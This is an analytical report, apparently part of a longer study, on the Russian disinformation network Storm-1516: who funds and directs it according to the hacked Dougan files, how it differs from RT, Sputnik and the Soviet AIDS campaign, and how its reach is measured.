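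The evidence linking Storm-1516 to the three stories varies in strength. The Talarico attribution rests on Graphika's judgement and a documented chain of accounts. Linvill thought the Brown video probably came from the same network because accounts that shared it had shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The Associated Press published that assessment, which covered only Talarico and Brown, on the morning of 28 October, the date of the ALERT X post. YAC News also attributes the Jackson video to Storm-1516. The similar dubbing makes this plausible, but Matryoshka also forges news reports and could have made the video.

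All three targets were Democrats in contested Senate races. But on 21 October, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said a classified report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Linvill also thinks Ukraine is Moscow's main issue, and that the operators look for stories Americans are already telling. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but he said it is possible to reinforce what people already believe.

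CISA, which had helped publicly identify Russian fakes before the 2024 election, did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the new ones. By then, X had removed the first posts of the Talarico and Brown videos and suspended the users who posted them. On 27 October, a week before the vote, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

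## The hacked Dougan files: who pays and who gives orders

Researchers tied the false Talarico story to Storm-1516 through the accounts that spread it. Such evidence can link fake stories to each other, but it rarely reveals who paid for them. On 10 November 2026, a week after the midterms, hackers published files from the computers of John Mark Dougan, the former American police officer behind the CopyCop sites. The files contain several years of his messages with the people he worked for in Moscow.

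The hackers support Ukraine and call themselves BORSCHT, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star. Two newsrooms, Correctiv and the exiled Russian investigative outlet The Insider, had seen the files before publication.

### How far the archive can be trusted

Bernhard explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026) that Correctiv got access to the files from someone who wants to stay anonymous. The files reconstruct Dougan's desktop and include chats from several messaging services, emails, documents, photographs and browser data. Correctiv's reporters checked samples and compared them with other data where they could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the files.

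Ling could make a better check because he had exchanged messages with Dougan. He found hundreds of their messages in the files, going back more than three years. A forger working from public sources could not have known what they said.

This makes a wholesale forgery very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every file is authentic. Somebody could have added a few false documents to a genuine collection, and a check of samples might miss them. Correctiv's source also said the data were incomplete. The hackers may have failed to copy some files, or someone may have removed them, and a reader of the archive can't tell which.

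Even a complete copy of the files would show only Dougan's view of the operation. It would reveal little about a superior who never wrote to him, or about an actor or video editor whom someone else had hired.

### Valery Korovin's centre

Every few weeks, Valery Korovin, director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), called Dougan and the rest of the team to a meeting at 11 Bryusov Lane in Moscow. Alexander Dugin, an ultranationalist philosopher, co-founded the think tank and runs his Eurasian Movement from the same address. Dugin's daughter Daria worked at the CGE until a car bomb killed her in 2022.

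Bernhard traces Dougan's work for the centre to 2021, when he was getting by as an IT consultant. The centre was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after its website and live streams. Dougan's connection with Korovin is therefore about two years older than Storm-1516.

The group also included Alexey Kiristaev, who had worked for Yevgeny Prigozhin's media empire. VIGINUM had inferred a connection with Prigozhin's organisation from shared outlets and methods. Kiristaev's career adds a personal connection, but it doesn't show that a whole team moved from one employer to the other.

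The centre's deputy director was Yuri Khoroshenky, who also goes by Khoroshevsky. According to The Insider's *Johnny on the spot* (2026), this job was a cover, and he was an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, which is known for sabotage. He did not hide his position at the centre, and The Insider links to the programme of an October 2022 conference as evidence of it.

### Receipts, requests and orders

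Bernhard and Hock report that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites. They conclude that the centre financed Dougan's work. Investigators had previously connected the sites to Dougan through servers and registration details, which show who controls a website but not who pays for it.

The dates of these receipts limit what they can prove about Storm-1516. Its first known story appeared in August 2023, and in 2022, when some of the receipts were issued, DC Weekly was still copying other outlets' articles word for word. The receipts from that year show who kept Dougan's sites running before the operators needed them for fabrications, but not who paid for the fake Cartier video.

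The archive also contains requests to publish. On 19 May 2022, Khoroshenky sent Dougan two links and asked him to post both on his Telegram channel. One led to the channel of Tim Kirby, a host on the Russian broadcasters Tsargrad and RT, and the other to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Both concerned the false story that American laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia were doing something sinister. Unit 29155 invented that story in 2018, according to The Insider's Russian original, Dada Lyndell's *Неуловимый Джо* (2026).

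Dougan posted the links at once. His followers would have seen an American recommending two channels, with no sign that anyone had asked him to. The exchange took place fifteen months before Storm-1516's first story, and Simeon Boikov later used the same method with American influencers.

Khoroshenky was blunter with Korovin, judging by an earlier set of documents. A European intelligence service obtained more than 150 of them, which The Washington Post described in October 2024 in a report that the Sun Journal also carried. Khoroshenky sent Korovin tasks for Dougan and other foreign reporters in Moscow. He once wanted them to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and said, "Then we will give bonuses to everyone."

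The two collections name the same people and give roughly the same dates. The Post's documents record payments from Khoroshenky to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022, and the receipts in the hacked archive begin the same year. But the Post's documents run to August 2024, well into Storm-1516's first year, and include payments made that year, after the sites had begun to have trouble using Western AI systems. They also record Dougan boasting to Korovin, the centre's director, about how widely other media had picked up the false Cartier story. This links Korovin to one of the network's fabrications, but it shows that he heard about its success, not that he ordered it.

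### The article program

According to Correctiv, the campaign centered on a program that Dougan built himself. The archive contains a simulation of the program, which used AI to produce articles and publish them in bulk. Ling reports that it had published more than 20,000 articles on 45 fake news sites.

Twenty thousand articles is fewer than might be expected from 45 sites. Recorded Future had found that each CopyCop site published about one article an hour in spring 2024, a rate at which 45 sites would produce that many in less than nineteen days. The total may cover only a short period, or the sites may have slowed down. Investigators have also linked several hundred sites to the network, so Dougan may have run the others separately or let them lapse.

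Dougan had instructed his AI tools to make the text read as though a person had written it. NewsGuard, working from the same files, reported that he had also tried to manipulate AI chatbots.

"Heart of the campaign" fairly describes Dougan's own part, but it fits Storm-1516 as a whole less well, because the network's most widely seen stories depended mainly on videos and influencers.

### A badly paid propagandist

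In July 2022 Dougan queued for hours at a migration centre outside Moscow to apply for a residence permit. He had to prove that he had 165,000 roubles in the bank, about $2,800 at the time, but he did not have that much. A friend he called "oligarch Igor" had sent him 70,000 roubles a few days earlier, and Dougan joked that the money would not stay in the account for long. He was still short of money three months after the first transfer from Khoroshenky, the GRU officer, in the Post's documents.

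The Insider concludes that Dougan received virtually no money. That is compatible with the receipts, because someone could pay for his servers and web addresses without paying him much of a salary. By 2026 he was complaining that he earned less than a delivery driver, according to *New Leak Reveals How American Fugitive Helped Russia Interfere* (2026) in the newsletter Uniting Now.

His employers also had leverage over him because he faced extortion and wiretapping charges in Florida. Korovin and Khoroshenky pointed out that he had few other places to go. They ostensibly supported his application for Russian citizenship, which dragged on until the summer of 2023. At one point he was so frustrated that he spoke of asking the Chinese embassy for help.

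The quarrels continued after Dougan received Russian citizenship. In March 2026, after Russia's communications regulator had begun blocking Telegram, he told his Moscow friends that he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against the censorship. Korovin tried to calm him down, writing that it had hardly been worth moving to Russia to go to prison when he could have done that in America. Dougan also threatened to leave for Belarus. The Insider portrays him by this stage as broke and largely forgotten, still offering his services to security officials who had tired of him.

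Bloomberg found that Storm-1516 was producing new stories in early 2026 at twice the rate of a year before. If Dougan had been directing it, or if it had depended on his websites, his falling-out with his employers should have slowed it down. Correctiv calls him its architect, which may be true of the early fake newspapers, but by 2026 other people must have been doing much of the work.

### What governments had already concluded

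Before the hack, the public case against the centre rested mainly on the Post's documents and on government statements. The American and European governments presented their conclusions with varying amounts of evidence:

| Date | Who | Main finding about money or orders | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Washington Post | Khoroshenky paid Dougan and sent him tasks through Korovin | The Post's account of documents that an intelligence service supplied |
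| December 2024 | US Treasury | The GRU directed and financed the centre's work | A statement of reasons, without the underlying evidence |
| May 2025 | VIGINUM | Khoroshenky was central, and people close to Prigozhin and Dugin were involved | A long report, based on open sources |
| December 2025 | EU | Dougan received Russian support and instructions to influence elections | A statement of reasons |
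| November 2026 | Correctiv and The Insider | The centre paid for Dougan's sites | The hacked archive |

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the centre and on Korovin on 31 December 2024. It said the GRU's money had helped to build and maintain an AI server, run at least 100 websites and cover part of the rent for the flat where the server stood. The detail about the rent suggests that the Treasury had specific information, perhaps from intercepted messages or accounts, but it did not publish any.

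In 2025, the EU sanctioned several people it held responsible for the campaign, including Dougan in December. Sanctions are administrative decisions that a government can impose without first proving its case in court, but it must name each person and give a reason that they can challenge.

These findings are less independent than the table might suggest. The Treasury acted ten weeks after the Post's report, and allied governments could have been using the same documents. The hacked archive reached the public by another route, but some of the European service's material may have come from the same machines as the archive. That material contains messages among the same three men, and the Post did not say how the service had obtained it.

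The Post's report changed the minds of researchers who had been studying the network from outside. The gnidaproject team admits in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that it had been "really sceptical" that Korovin and the centre were involved. It then came to see a website it had been looking into as a key to connecting some of the people behind the operation. These researchers knew the network well, but websites and posting patterns alone had not led them to the centre.

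VIGINUM was more cautious about Khoroshenky than most of the later press coverage. It placed him at the centre of the operation as a "suspected" GRU officer who "possibly" belonged to Unit 29155, according to a summary quoted in Encyc's *Yury Khoroshenky*. By 2026, an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project article republished by the Odessa Journal credited VIGINUM with determining that the unit directly coordinated Storm-1516. The French agency may have learned more since, or later coverage may have dropped its qualifications.

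### The denials

Dougan told the Post in 2024 that he was not behind sites such as DC Weekly, did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky and had no connection with the Russian government. "No one sends me money for anything," he said. He later suggested that someone had fabricated the documents.

The archive contradicts him on most of this. It contains his chats with both men, the receipts for the websites, and his private reaction to the Post's report. He sent the report to his friends, told them he loved the photograph, and decided that one of them, a former British soldier, had leaked the information. He considered suing the man. He would have had little reason to look for a leak if he believed the documents were forgeries.

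Dougan was also in regular contact with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In June 2026 he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his handler there.

Korovin called the Post's findings "accidentally combined moments of information" and said he was an academic interested in ideas. Khoroshenky did not respond to the newspaper. Dugin denied any link with the GRU and said his movement had no official partnership with the Defence Ministry, although one of the documents, from 2022, described the movement as actively cooperating with the ministry. The receipts don't settle Dugin's own role, because they concern the centre's deputy director, and Dugin, who founded the centre, may not have handled its bills.

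Moscow has not accepted responsibility either, and its embassy in Berlin rejected Germany's accusation.

### How intermediaries hide the money

The operators move money much as they move stories. Each recipient sees only the previous person in the chain, as The South African saw only its broker and @AlphaFox78 saw only Boikov. OCCRP found a similar arrangement around Anonymous News, a German far-right outlet that had published one of the network's false stories about President Macron. An impoverished Bulgarian was the intermediary between the German activists and security officers in Moscow.

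The centre serves the same purpose higher up. A think tank's payments to a consultant for maintaining websites look unremarkable, and its deputy director can send the receipts himself, whereas a transfer from a military intelligence agency to the owner of an American-looking newspaper would be damning. The Insider adds that Dougan acted as a "miniature cryptocurrency exchange" for the GRU, which implies that he also changed money for its officers. Payments through a private individual's cryptocurrency account are harder to connect with a government.

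Laundered stories are easier to trace than laundered payments. A false story has to appear in public at every stage, so researchers can archive each article and compare the dates. Payments are private, and investigators usually learn of them only when a recipient talks, as the influencer in Massachusetts did, or when someone steals the records. Investigators could therefore reconstruct the route of the Cartier story within about two months, but the first documents about who was paying Dougan became public a year after the story appeared.

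The arrangement works only if the people in the middle know very little. But Dougan had his paymasters' names, their receipts and years of their messages on his own computers, so a single hack exposed the people above him.

Intermediaries also make it harder for the sponsors to know what they are buying. Dougan told Korovin in 2023 that DC Weekly had hundreds of thousands of views a month and that its AI-written articles were "superlative". He was asking Korovin for money and support, so he had reason to exaggerate. Investigators who use the leaked messages to judge the network's success should allow for this.

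### Who directs the whole operation

Public accounts name several organisations as the force behind Storm-1516. The evidence for them differs a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The centre paid for Dougan's websites | Hacked receipts, the Post's documents, the US Treasury | Documented |
| Khoroshenky gave Dougan and Korovin tasks | Messages in both collections | Documented |
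| Khoroshenky belongs to Unit 29155 | Unnamed European officials, The Insider, VIGINUM with reservations | Probable |
| Veterans of Prigozhin's troll factory work on the operation | Microsoft's assessment, shared methods and outlets, Kiristaev's career | Probable |
| The Foundation to Battle Injustice produces stories | Clemson's research, joint campaigns that gnidaproject identified | Good for some stories |
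| Sergei Kiriyenko's office directs or coordinates the operation | Intelligence officials, leaked files from the Social Design Agency | Uncertain |

The case for Unit 29155 depends on who Khoroshenky is. The Post's documents identify Dougan's GRU contact only by his cover name. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, gave the newspaper his real name and unit. Several investigators have since said the same, but it is hard to tell how many confirmed it independently. Even if he does belong to the unit, the fact that he pays the bills and assigns tasks doesn't prove that the unit approves every story.

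Korovin may have sought a military sponsor. In June 2019 he wrote to the Defence Ministry, which includes the GRU, and proposed that his centre organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". The letter makes the centre look more like a contractor that offered its services than a front the GRU set up.

Microsoft's assessment about Prigozhin's former staff concerns who does the work rather than who pays or gives orders. The timing makes it plausible. Prigozhin's business empire began to break up after his failed mutiny in June 2023, and people who knew how to hire amateur actors and buy space in African newspapers would have been looking for a new employer that summer. Storm-1516's first known story appeared on 20 August, three days before he died in a plane crash, so the operation can't have been a response to his death.

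Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice is one place these people are likely to have gone. Warren, Linvill and their colleagues at Clemson pointed to it as a source of the network's stories. gnidaproject labels some early 2026 campaigns as joint work with the foundation, which suggests that the foundation is one of several producers.

The claim about Kiriyenko concerns the most senior official and has the least public evidence. He is the first deputy head of Russia's Presidential Administration, which serves Vladimir Putin. In September 2024, US prosecutors published internal documents as evidence that he oversaw Doppelganger, the campaign of cloned newspaper websites, and that the Social Design Agency helped to run it. Lyndell's *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (2026) names Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind that campaign. So his office has experience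 of such work, but Doppelganger is a separate operation from Storm-1516.

Intelligence officials have linked Storm-1516 to Kiriyenko's office, and a more recent leak from the Social Design Agency offers some support for this. The leak includes proposals for campaigns against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries, and screenshots from an internal messaging server that appears to be associated with the company. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* concludes that the files point to coordination between Storm-1516 and the Presidential Administration, but says only that they "may indicate" some coordination between the administration and the GRU.

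Two organisations can coordinate, by sharing a list of targets or agreeing to stay out of each other's way, without either giving the other orders. Overlapping targets are weak evidence even of coordination, because Armenia was holding an election that mattered to Moscow and any Russian propagandist would have thought of targeting it. The proposals are also sales documents that describe what a contractor would like the government to pay for.

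These claims can all be true if they describe different jobs. Kiriyenko's office could set political priorities, and the GRU could supply money and an officer to manage it. The centre would employ people such as Dougan, while former Prigozhin staff wrote scripts and found actors. Only the stronger versions of the claims conflict, because Unit 29155 and the Presidential Administration can't both have the final say over the same stories. The foundation also can't be the sole producer if other teams make some of the videos.

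Such a scheme calls for some caution, because almost any Russian organisation could fit into it. By the same reasoning, Dougan's friendly relations with an FSB handler would make the FSB a partner too, though he may simply have been trying to sell the same work twice. The documents establish a much shorter chain, from Khoroshenky to Korovin and Dougan, with money and instructions going down it and boasts about page views coming back up.

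## How this differs from Soviet campaigns and from RT and Sputnik

Khoroshenky's payments to Dougan were supposed to stay secret. The Russian government also pays for RT and Sputnik, its main news outlets for foreign audiences, but their funding and ownership are public. The KGB's methods were closer to Storm-1516's. In the 1980s, the KGB planted a false story about AIDS in an Indian newspaper, and Soviet journalists later cited that newspaper as their source.

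### White, grey and black propaganda

Writers on propaganda often classify it by whether the audience can tell who is behind it. White propaganda names its real source, grey propaganda obscures the source, and black propaganda gives a false one. American Foreign Relations' *Types of propaganda* uses Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, as an example of white propaganda.

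Some definitions also depend on whether the content is true. O'Donnell and Jowett (2018) class John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as white in *What Is Propaganda*, partly because it was neither deceitful nor false. By that standard, a false report under RT's own logo would not count as white. Classifying propaganda by its source alone makes Russian outlets easier to compare, since they publish falsehoods under both their own names and invented ones.

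A single Storm-1516 story can pass through all three categories in less than a week. The false Cartier story began as black propaganda on 30 September 2023, with a woman posing as a former intern. Two days later it became grey when it appeared in The Nation, a real Nigerian newspaper whose readers could not see who had supplied the article. On 5 October it became white when Russia's embassy in London posted a link to the article under its own name, though the embassy's followers still did not know who had invented the story.

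Black propagandists often pose as the people they want to discredit, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook. Storm-1516's operators did this in November 2025, after Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau announced a real investigation into the embezzlement of $100 million. They copied the bureau's style in a video falsely reporting that investigators had found foreign passports for Zelensky and $14 million in cash. Euromaidan Press reported that the video had 4 million views.

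Doppelganger clones newspaper websites, and the Pravda network republishes material in bulk. Like Storm-1516, both hide their source, but neither depends on invented witnesses and a planned series of publishers. By 2026 the Pravda network had 280 sites in 49 languages, according to NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, and in 2025 it published about 6.3 million articles that advanced 115 false claims.

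### What an RT viewer can know

RT and Sputnik publish every day under the same names, so their audiences can learn their editorial line and allow for it. That line comes partly from the Kremlin, which sends Russian media a confidential daily list of talking points known as a *temnik*. In August 2022, Meduza reported that it had obtained a *temnik* with instructions to present the invasion of Ukraine as a fight against "godless people".

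State media can often mislead by choosing and framing real facts. Since 2005, the United States has helped Ukrainian laboratories store dangerous pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. Ukraine runs the laboratories and pays most of their costs. Russian officials and state media falsely present this programme as a network of American bioweapons laboratories. Roache, Tewa and colleagues, in *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center*, found state-owned outlets making similar claims as early as 2016. The Insider says the GRU's Unit 29155 invented the story in 2018, but the unit probably built on an accusation already circulating.

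Russian institutions also tell plain falsehoods under their own names. After Russian troops left the Ukrainian town of Bucha in spring 2022, the Foreign Ministry stated that "not a single local resident has suffered from any violent action". Satellite pictures showed bodies lying in the street weeks earlier, while Russia controlled the town. Readers could take into account that the ministry was defending its own army. The supposed Cartier intern appeared to have no connection with Russia, so viewers had less reason to suspect her motives.

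A permanent name also makes an outlet easier to ban. After the full-scale invasion in February 2022, the EU, Britain and Canada banned RT and Sputnik, and YouTube and X blocked both in Europe. RT's American channel closed after television distributors dropped it. Meta, which owns Facebook, banned both outlets in September 2024, the same month the US government said RT had "moved beyond being simply a media outlet".

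RT's broadcasts are white propaganda, but the organisation has not always acted openly. US prosecutors accused two RT employees of secretly funding American influencers through Tenet Media.

### NewsGuard's count for 2025

By December 2025, NewsGuard had debunked 400 false claims that Russia had spread about the war in Ukraine. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) attributes 24 of that year's claims to Storm-1516 and 15 to RT and Sputnik combined, and concludes that covert influence operations had overtaken official state media as the biggest source of such claims.

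NewsGuard's analysts look for new claims in state media, known disinformation sources and widely read websites. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* explains that its Russia specialists regularly review more than 380 sources. When they find a suspicious claim, they look for evidence against it and write a report, which several editors check. NewsGuard adds the claim to its database only if credible evidence clearly shows that it is false.

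This is a careful way to establish that a claim is false, but it does not measure influence, because each claim counts once however many people saw it. NewsGuard found that Storm-1516's five claims in November 2025 had 43 million views, but it published no comparable figure for RT and Sputnik, so the count can't show which of them reached more people.

NewsGuard's count also leaves out much of what state broadcasters do. An RT report can mislead viewers by omitting half the facts without containing a single claim that NewsGuard could disprove. Storm-1516's stories are much easier to count because they make specific claims that can be checked, such as that someone bought a yacht. Any method based on provable falsehoods will tend to make an operation that invents events look more active than a broadcaster that slants them.

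NewsGuard's database also includes only the most significant claims. NewsGuard attributed 44 claims about the war to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and December 2025, so about 20 were from before 2025. VIGINUM found 35 operations against Ukraine by early March 2025. NewsGuard may have missed the others or considered them too minor to include.

Different choices about what to include produce very different totals for the same year:

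| Source of the claims | Subject | False claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RT and Sputnik | The war | 15 |
| Storm-1516 | The war | 24 |
| Storm-1516 | Ukraine directly | 25 |
| Storm-1516 | France and Germany | 30 |
| Pravda network | Ukraine and international politics | 115 |

The Storm-1516 figures for Ukraine and for France and Germany come from a later review by Huet and colleagues, who also found one claim about the United States. Together they more than double the operation's total, but a fair comparison would need RT and Sputnik's claims on the same subjects. The Pravda network had far more claims than either Storm-1516 or RT and Sputnik, although it mostly repeated what others had published. Calling Storm-1516 the "biggest source" is therefore fair only if "source" means whoever invents claims rather than whoever spreads them.

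RT and Sputnik are also only part of the Russian state's media. The total of 15 excludes the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the domestic television channels and the ministries. A story that Storm-1516 invented and RT repeated could reasonably belong in both totals. The count supports only the narrower conclusion that in 2025 Storm-1516 produced more provably false stories about the war than NewsGuard found on RT and Sputnik.

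### Whether sanctions caused the shift

Euromaidan Press attributes the shift to sanctions and bans that restrict state media but not covert operations. This is plausible because a government can ban RT by name, but Dougan's network could register 84 web addresses in a day. In April 2022, weeks after the bans, NewsGuard was already finding false claims about the war on anonymous websites and self-described think tanks, according to Axios' *Ukraine misinformation is spreading — and not just from Russia* (2022).

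Russia was using covert channels long before RT and Sputnik were banned in Europe. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François et al., 2020) describes a Russian operation that used fake accounts and forged documents from 2014 to 2020. It published at least 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms and most often targeted Ukraine. Prigozhin's troll factory operated in the same years. RT and Sputnik could still broadcast in Europe throughout that time, so the bans can't have been the original reason for working in secret.

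DC Weekly is an even closer example. In June 2021, eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was hiding RT's name from American readers. Linvill and Warren found that all its articles came from RT at the time. The operators saw some advantage in hiding the name even though those readers could still visit RT's own website.

The budget also makes it unlikely that Moscow is replacing its state broadcasters with covert operations. Russia planned to spend a record $388 million on RT in 2026, out of $1.77 billion for state media. The bans cover only some of the countries where RT has an audience, and NATO has published case studies of the technical workarounds RT and Sputnik adopted after the sanctions.

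The timing is also weak evidence that Storm-1516 was a response to the bans on RT and Sputnik. Its first known story appeared almost eighteen months after them, and the break-up of Prigozhin's media business that summer may explain the date better.

A better test would use the same criteria to compare the number of false claims on RT and Sputnik before and after 2022, because the figures for 2025 alone can't show a change. NewsGuard has tracked Russian sources since 2018, so it may have some of the data. The explanation would be stronger if RT's total fell sharply after the bans while covert operations grew.

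Sanctions probably made hidden channels more useful in Europe, where RT had become harder to reach. But even without restrictions, RT would be a poor choice for some of these stories. Few Texans would have believed a false accusation against James Talarico from RT, whereas a supposed former pupil could seem to have first-hand knowledge.

### Operation Denver

The AIDS story is the best-documented Soviet example of laundering. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, helped the KGB with the campaign and codenamed it "Denver". Many accounts call it Operation Infektion, but the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring write in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* that they found no such name for it in the East German or Bulgarian files.

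On 17 July 1983, Patriot, an Indian newspaper the KGB had set up to spread pro-Soviet propaganda, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, who claimed to be a well-known American scientist, falsely stated that the Pentagon had created AIDS through experiments at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and that similar work in Pakistan could bring the disease to India. Most of the other details were accurate, and the historian Thomas Rid estimates that only about a fifth of the letter was forgery, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

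The letter attracted little attention, and the KGB did not try again for two years. On 7 September 1985, it sent a secret telegram asking its ally, Bulgaria's intelligence service, to help spread the story. As evidence, the KGB cited facts that had supposedly appeared in the Indian press, but it was referring to the letter it had planted there itself.

The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* did the same in public on 30 October 1985. Its article, "Panic in the West", cited Patriot for the Fort Detrick claim. CIA analysts considered this article, rather than the letter, the real start of the worldwide campaign. The letter had appeared 27 months earlier, and Soviet readers could not easily discover that the foreign newspaper belonged to the KGB's network.

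Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Germany, then gave the story a named scientific source. He and his wife Lilli wrote a study arguing that American researchers had made the virus by combining two others. In August and September 1986, delegates and journalists at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe received copies in a brochure. The Stasi claimed to have helped photocopy and distribute it. Segal always said he had begun the research on his own initiative, and he defended the theory until he died in 1995.

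Western scientists were tracing the virus to Africa, correctly as it turned out, but many African journalists and politicians heard this as blame and so welcomed the study. At the end of October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, became the first major Western outlet to run a story based on Segal's claims. On 31 October *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed a cartoon that attributed the theory to "some Western researchers", as the cover of the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) shows. Russian newspapers did something similar in 2023 when they credited the Cartier story to a Nigerian newspaper.

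On 30 March 1987, CBS News told its American viewers about the Soviet accusation about AIDS without challenging it. Bailey (1987), a State Department official, wrote in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* that by April the story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries.

| Stage | AIDS story | Cartier story |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Letter from an unnamed "American scientist" | Video of a supposed intern |
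| Seeding | Patriot, July 1983 | YouTube, 30 September 2023 |
| Layering | *Literaturnaya Gazeta* cites Patriot, October 1985 | African news sites, 2 October |
| Amplification | Soviet and allied agencies, from 1985 | Woke Martin and DC Weekly, 3 October |
| Pickup | Sunday Express, October 1986; CBS, March 1987 | Large numbers of real users, from 4 October |

The campaign largely ended in October 1987. The US government had been exposing it, and Secretary of State George Shultz raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev. A week later, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that anyone had made the AIDS virus. AIDS was also spreading in the Soviet Union by then, so doctors there needed accurate information. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role.

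### What has changed since the 1980s

Linvill and Warren argue that digital technology lets the Storm-1516 operators distribute stories faster, in greater numbers and at lower cost than the KGB could. The evidence is strongest for speed. The false AIDS story took 44 months to get from *Patriot* to CBS, while the false Cartier story reached a million views on X in four days. Part of the difference is that the KGB left its story alone for two years, but the AIDS story still took 17 months to reach CBS after *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published its article.

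However, the two stories reached different kinds of audience. CBS was one of America's main television networks, while DC Weekly was the only apparently American news outlet where Linvill and Warren found the Cartier story. Social media lets the operators avoid editors, who were the KGB's main obstacle, but it doesn't give them the authority of a national news programme.

The cost of placing one story has clearly fallen. The KGB paid for a printed newspaper in India and had help from several allied services, some of which distributed leaflets around American bases. Storm-1516's operators could buy an article in The South African for about €620 and a post by an American influencer for $100. The total cost of either operation is unknown, and Storm-1516 also needs actors, servers and staff, so it may not be cheap overall.

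Storm-1516's stories cost less to produce, so a failed one matters less. When the letter in Patriot attracted no interest, the KGB built a campaign around the same story two years later. If a story fails, Storm-1516's operators can release another the following week. Bloomberg counted more than 190 in less than three years, many of which probably reached few people. The KGB had several other stories, including one about an American laboratory in Pakistan that supposedly bred disease-carrying mosquitoes, but it could not test new ones at that rate.

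The KGB had already created an outlet, Patriot, by Linvill and Warren's own account, although they call the creation of a seemingly mainstream news outlet an "entirely novel strategy". The novelty is that an outlet no longer needs journalists, printers or readers. DC Weekly's version of the Cartier story carried the name of Jessica Devlin, an invented correspondent whose portrait showed a real author, Judy Batalion. Much of the site's other content came from AI. Storm-1516 could set up a hundred German news sites in seven weeks and abandon one after a single article, which the KGB could not have done with newspapers.

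A reader can expose a disposable newspaper by looking up when its web address was registered. Patriot had existed for years by 1983, so it had no such weakness. The Storm-1516 operators sometimes avoid the problem by paying established newspapers, which is closer to the Soviet method. But their invented witnesses usually disappear within days, and they have nobody like Segal, a real scientist who apparently believed the theory and could answer questions about it in person.

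The two operations do choose subjects in a similar way. Some gay Americans already believed in 1983 that the American government had created AIDS, and many Black Americans had reason to distrust public health officials after the Tuskegee study, in which the government left men with syphilis untreated for decades. The KGB added Fort Detrick to the existing theory and took it abroad, Selvage explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. American conspiracy theorists then cited material that came from the KGB, which cited them in turn. The false accusations against Tim Walz in 2024 mixed Russian and American material in much the same way.

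The AIDS story has lasted far longer than any Storm-1516 story has had time to. A 2006 study found that as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed the virus had come from a government laboratory, though the KGB was only partly responsible for that belief. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki accepted several false theories about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick, and his government delayed effective treatment. Researchers estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. Nobody knows how many of those people would have died without the Soviet campaign. Russian outlets still use the theory, and Sputnik's French edition cited Segal in February 2018.

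### How state media and diplomats use the stories

The distinction between Storm-1516 and RT no longer holds once a fabrication is circulating. VIGINUM found that RT, Sputnik, RIA Novosti, TASS, Channel One and other Russian television channels had all repeated the network's stories. Diplomatic accounts had also repeated them, including those of the Russian embassies in Britain and South Africa. Websites that the US government has linked to each of Russia's three main intelligence services repeated them too.

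By this stage the state outlets can cite another publication as the source, as RT did with the Nigerian newspaper The Nation for the false Cartier story. If fact-checkers disprove the story, editors can protect their outlet's reputation by saying they only reported what someone else had published.

The editors who ran the story may not have known who made it, and VIGINUM regards most of the state outlets as opportunists. An editor in Moscow would have had good reason to run it without instructions, since it suited the government's line and already had a foreign source.

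DC Weekly, a fake American newspaper, also took ordinary content from Russian state media. It copied RT and published English translations of RIA Novosti articles, some of them probably produced by AI. It also helped launder stories that state media later repeated. A reader who saw the same Russian point of view in both places could mistake it for agreement between an American newspaper and a Russian one.

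The stories also reach Russians through Telegram. Within days of a story appearing on X or a website, the same small group of Russian-language channels almost always posts it. VIGINUM found that @golosmordora was usually first. Prigozhin's main news agency had listed that channel among its bloggers, and leaked documents from his companies show payments to another of the channels for posts. VIGINUM counts these channels as part of the network's organised amplification.

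VIGINUM thinks this last step lets the operators supply domestic propaganda with the same material. For a Russian reader, a foreign report that Zelensky has spent Western aid on jewellery seems to confirm what state television has been saying for years. The operators may also want this coverage because their sponsors in Moscow can more easily notice a story on Telegram or Channel One than a post on X seen by a few thousand Americans.

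## Reach, effect and attempts to interrupt the chain

Dougan reported his success to Korovin in page views, and Western researchers also tend to measure Storm-1516's stories by the views they collect. But one person can produce several views, people who see a story may not believe it, and those who do may vote as they would have anyway. The evidence gets thinner at each step:

| Quantity | Best public evidence | What is missing |
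|---|---|---|
| Views | X's counters, which NewsGuard and others add up | A way to separate people from bots and repeat viewing |
| People reached | Rough estimates for another Russian campaign | The number of different users who saw a Storm-1516 story |
| Belief | A survey experiment with DC Weekly articles | A test of the staged videos |
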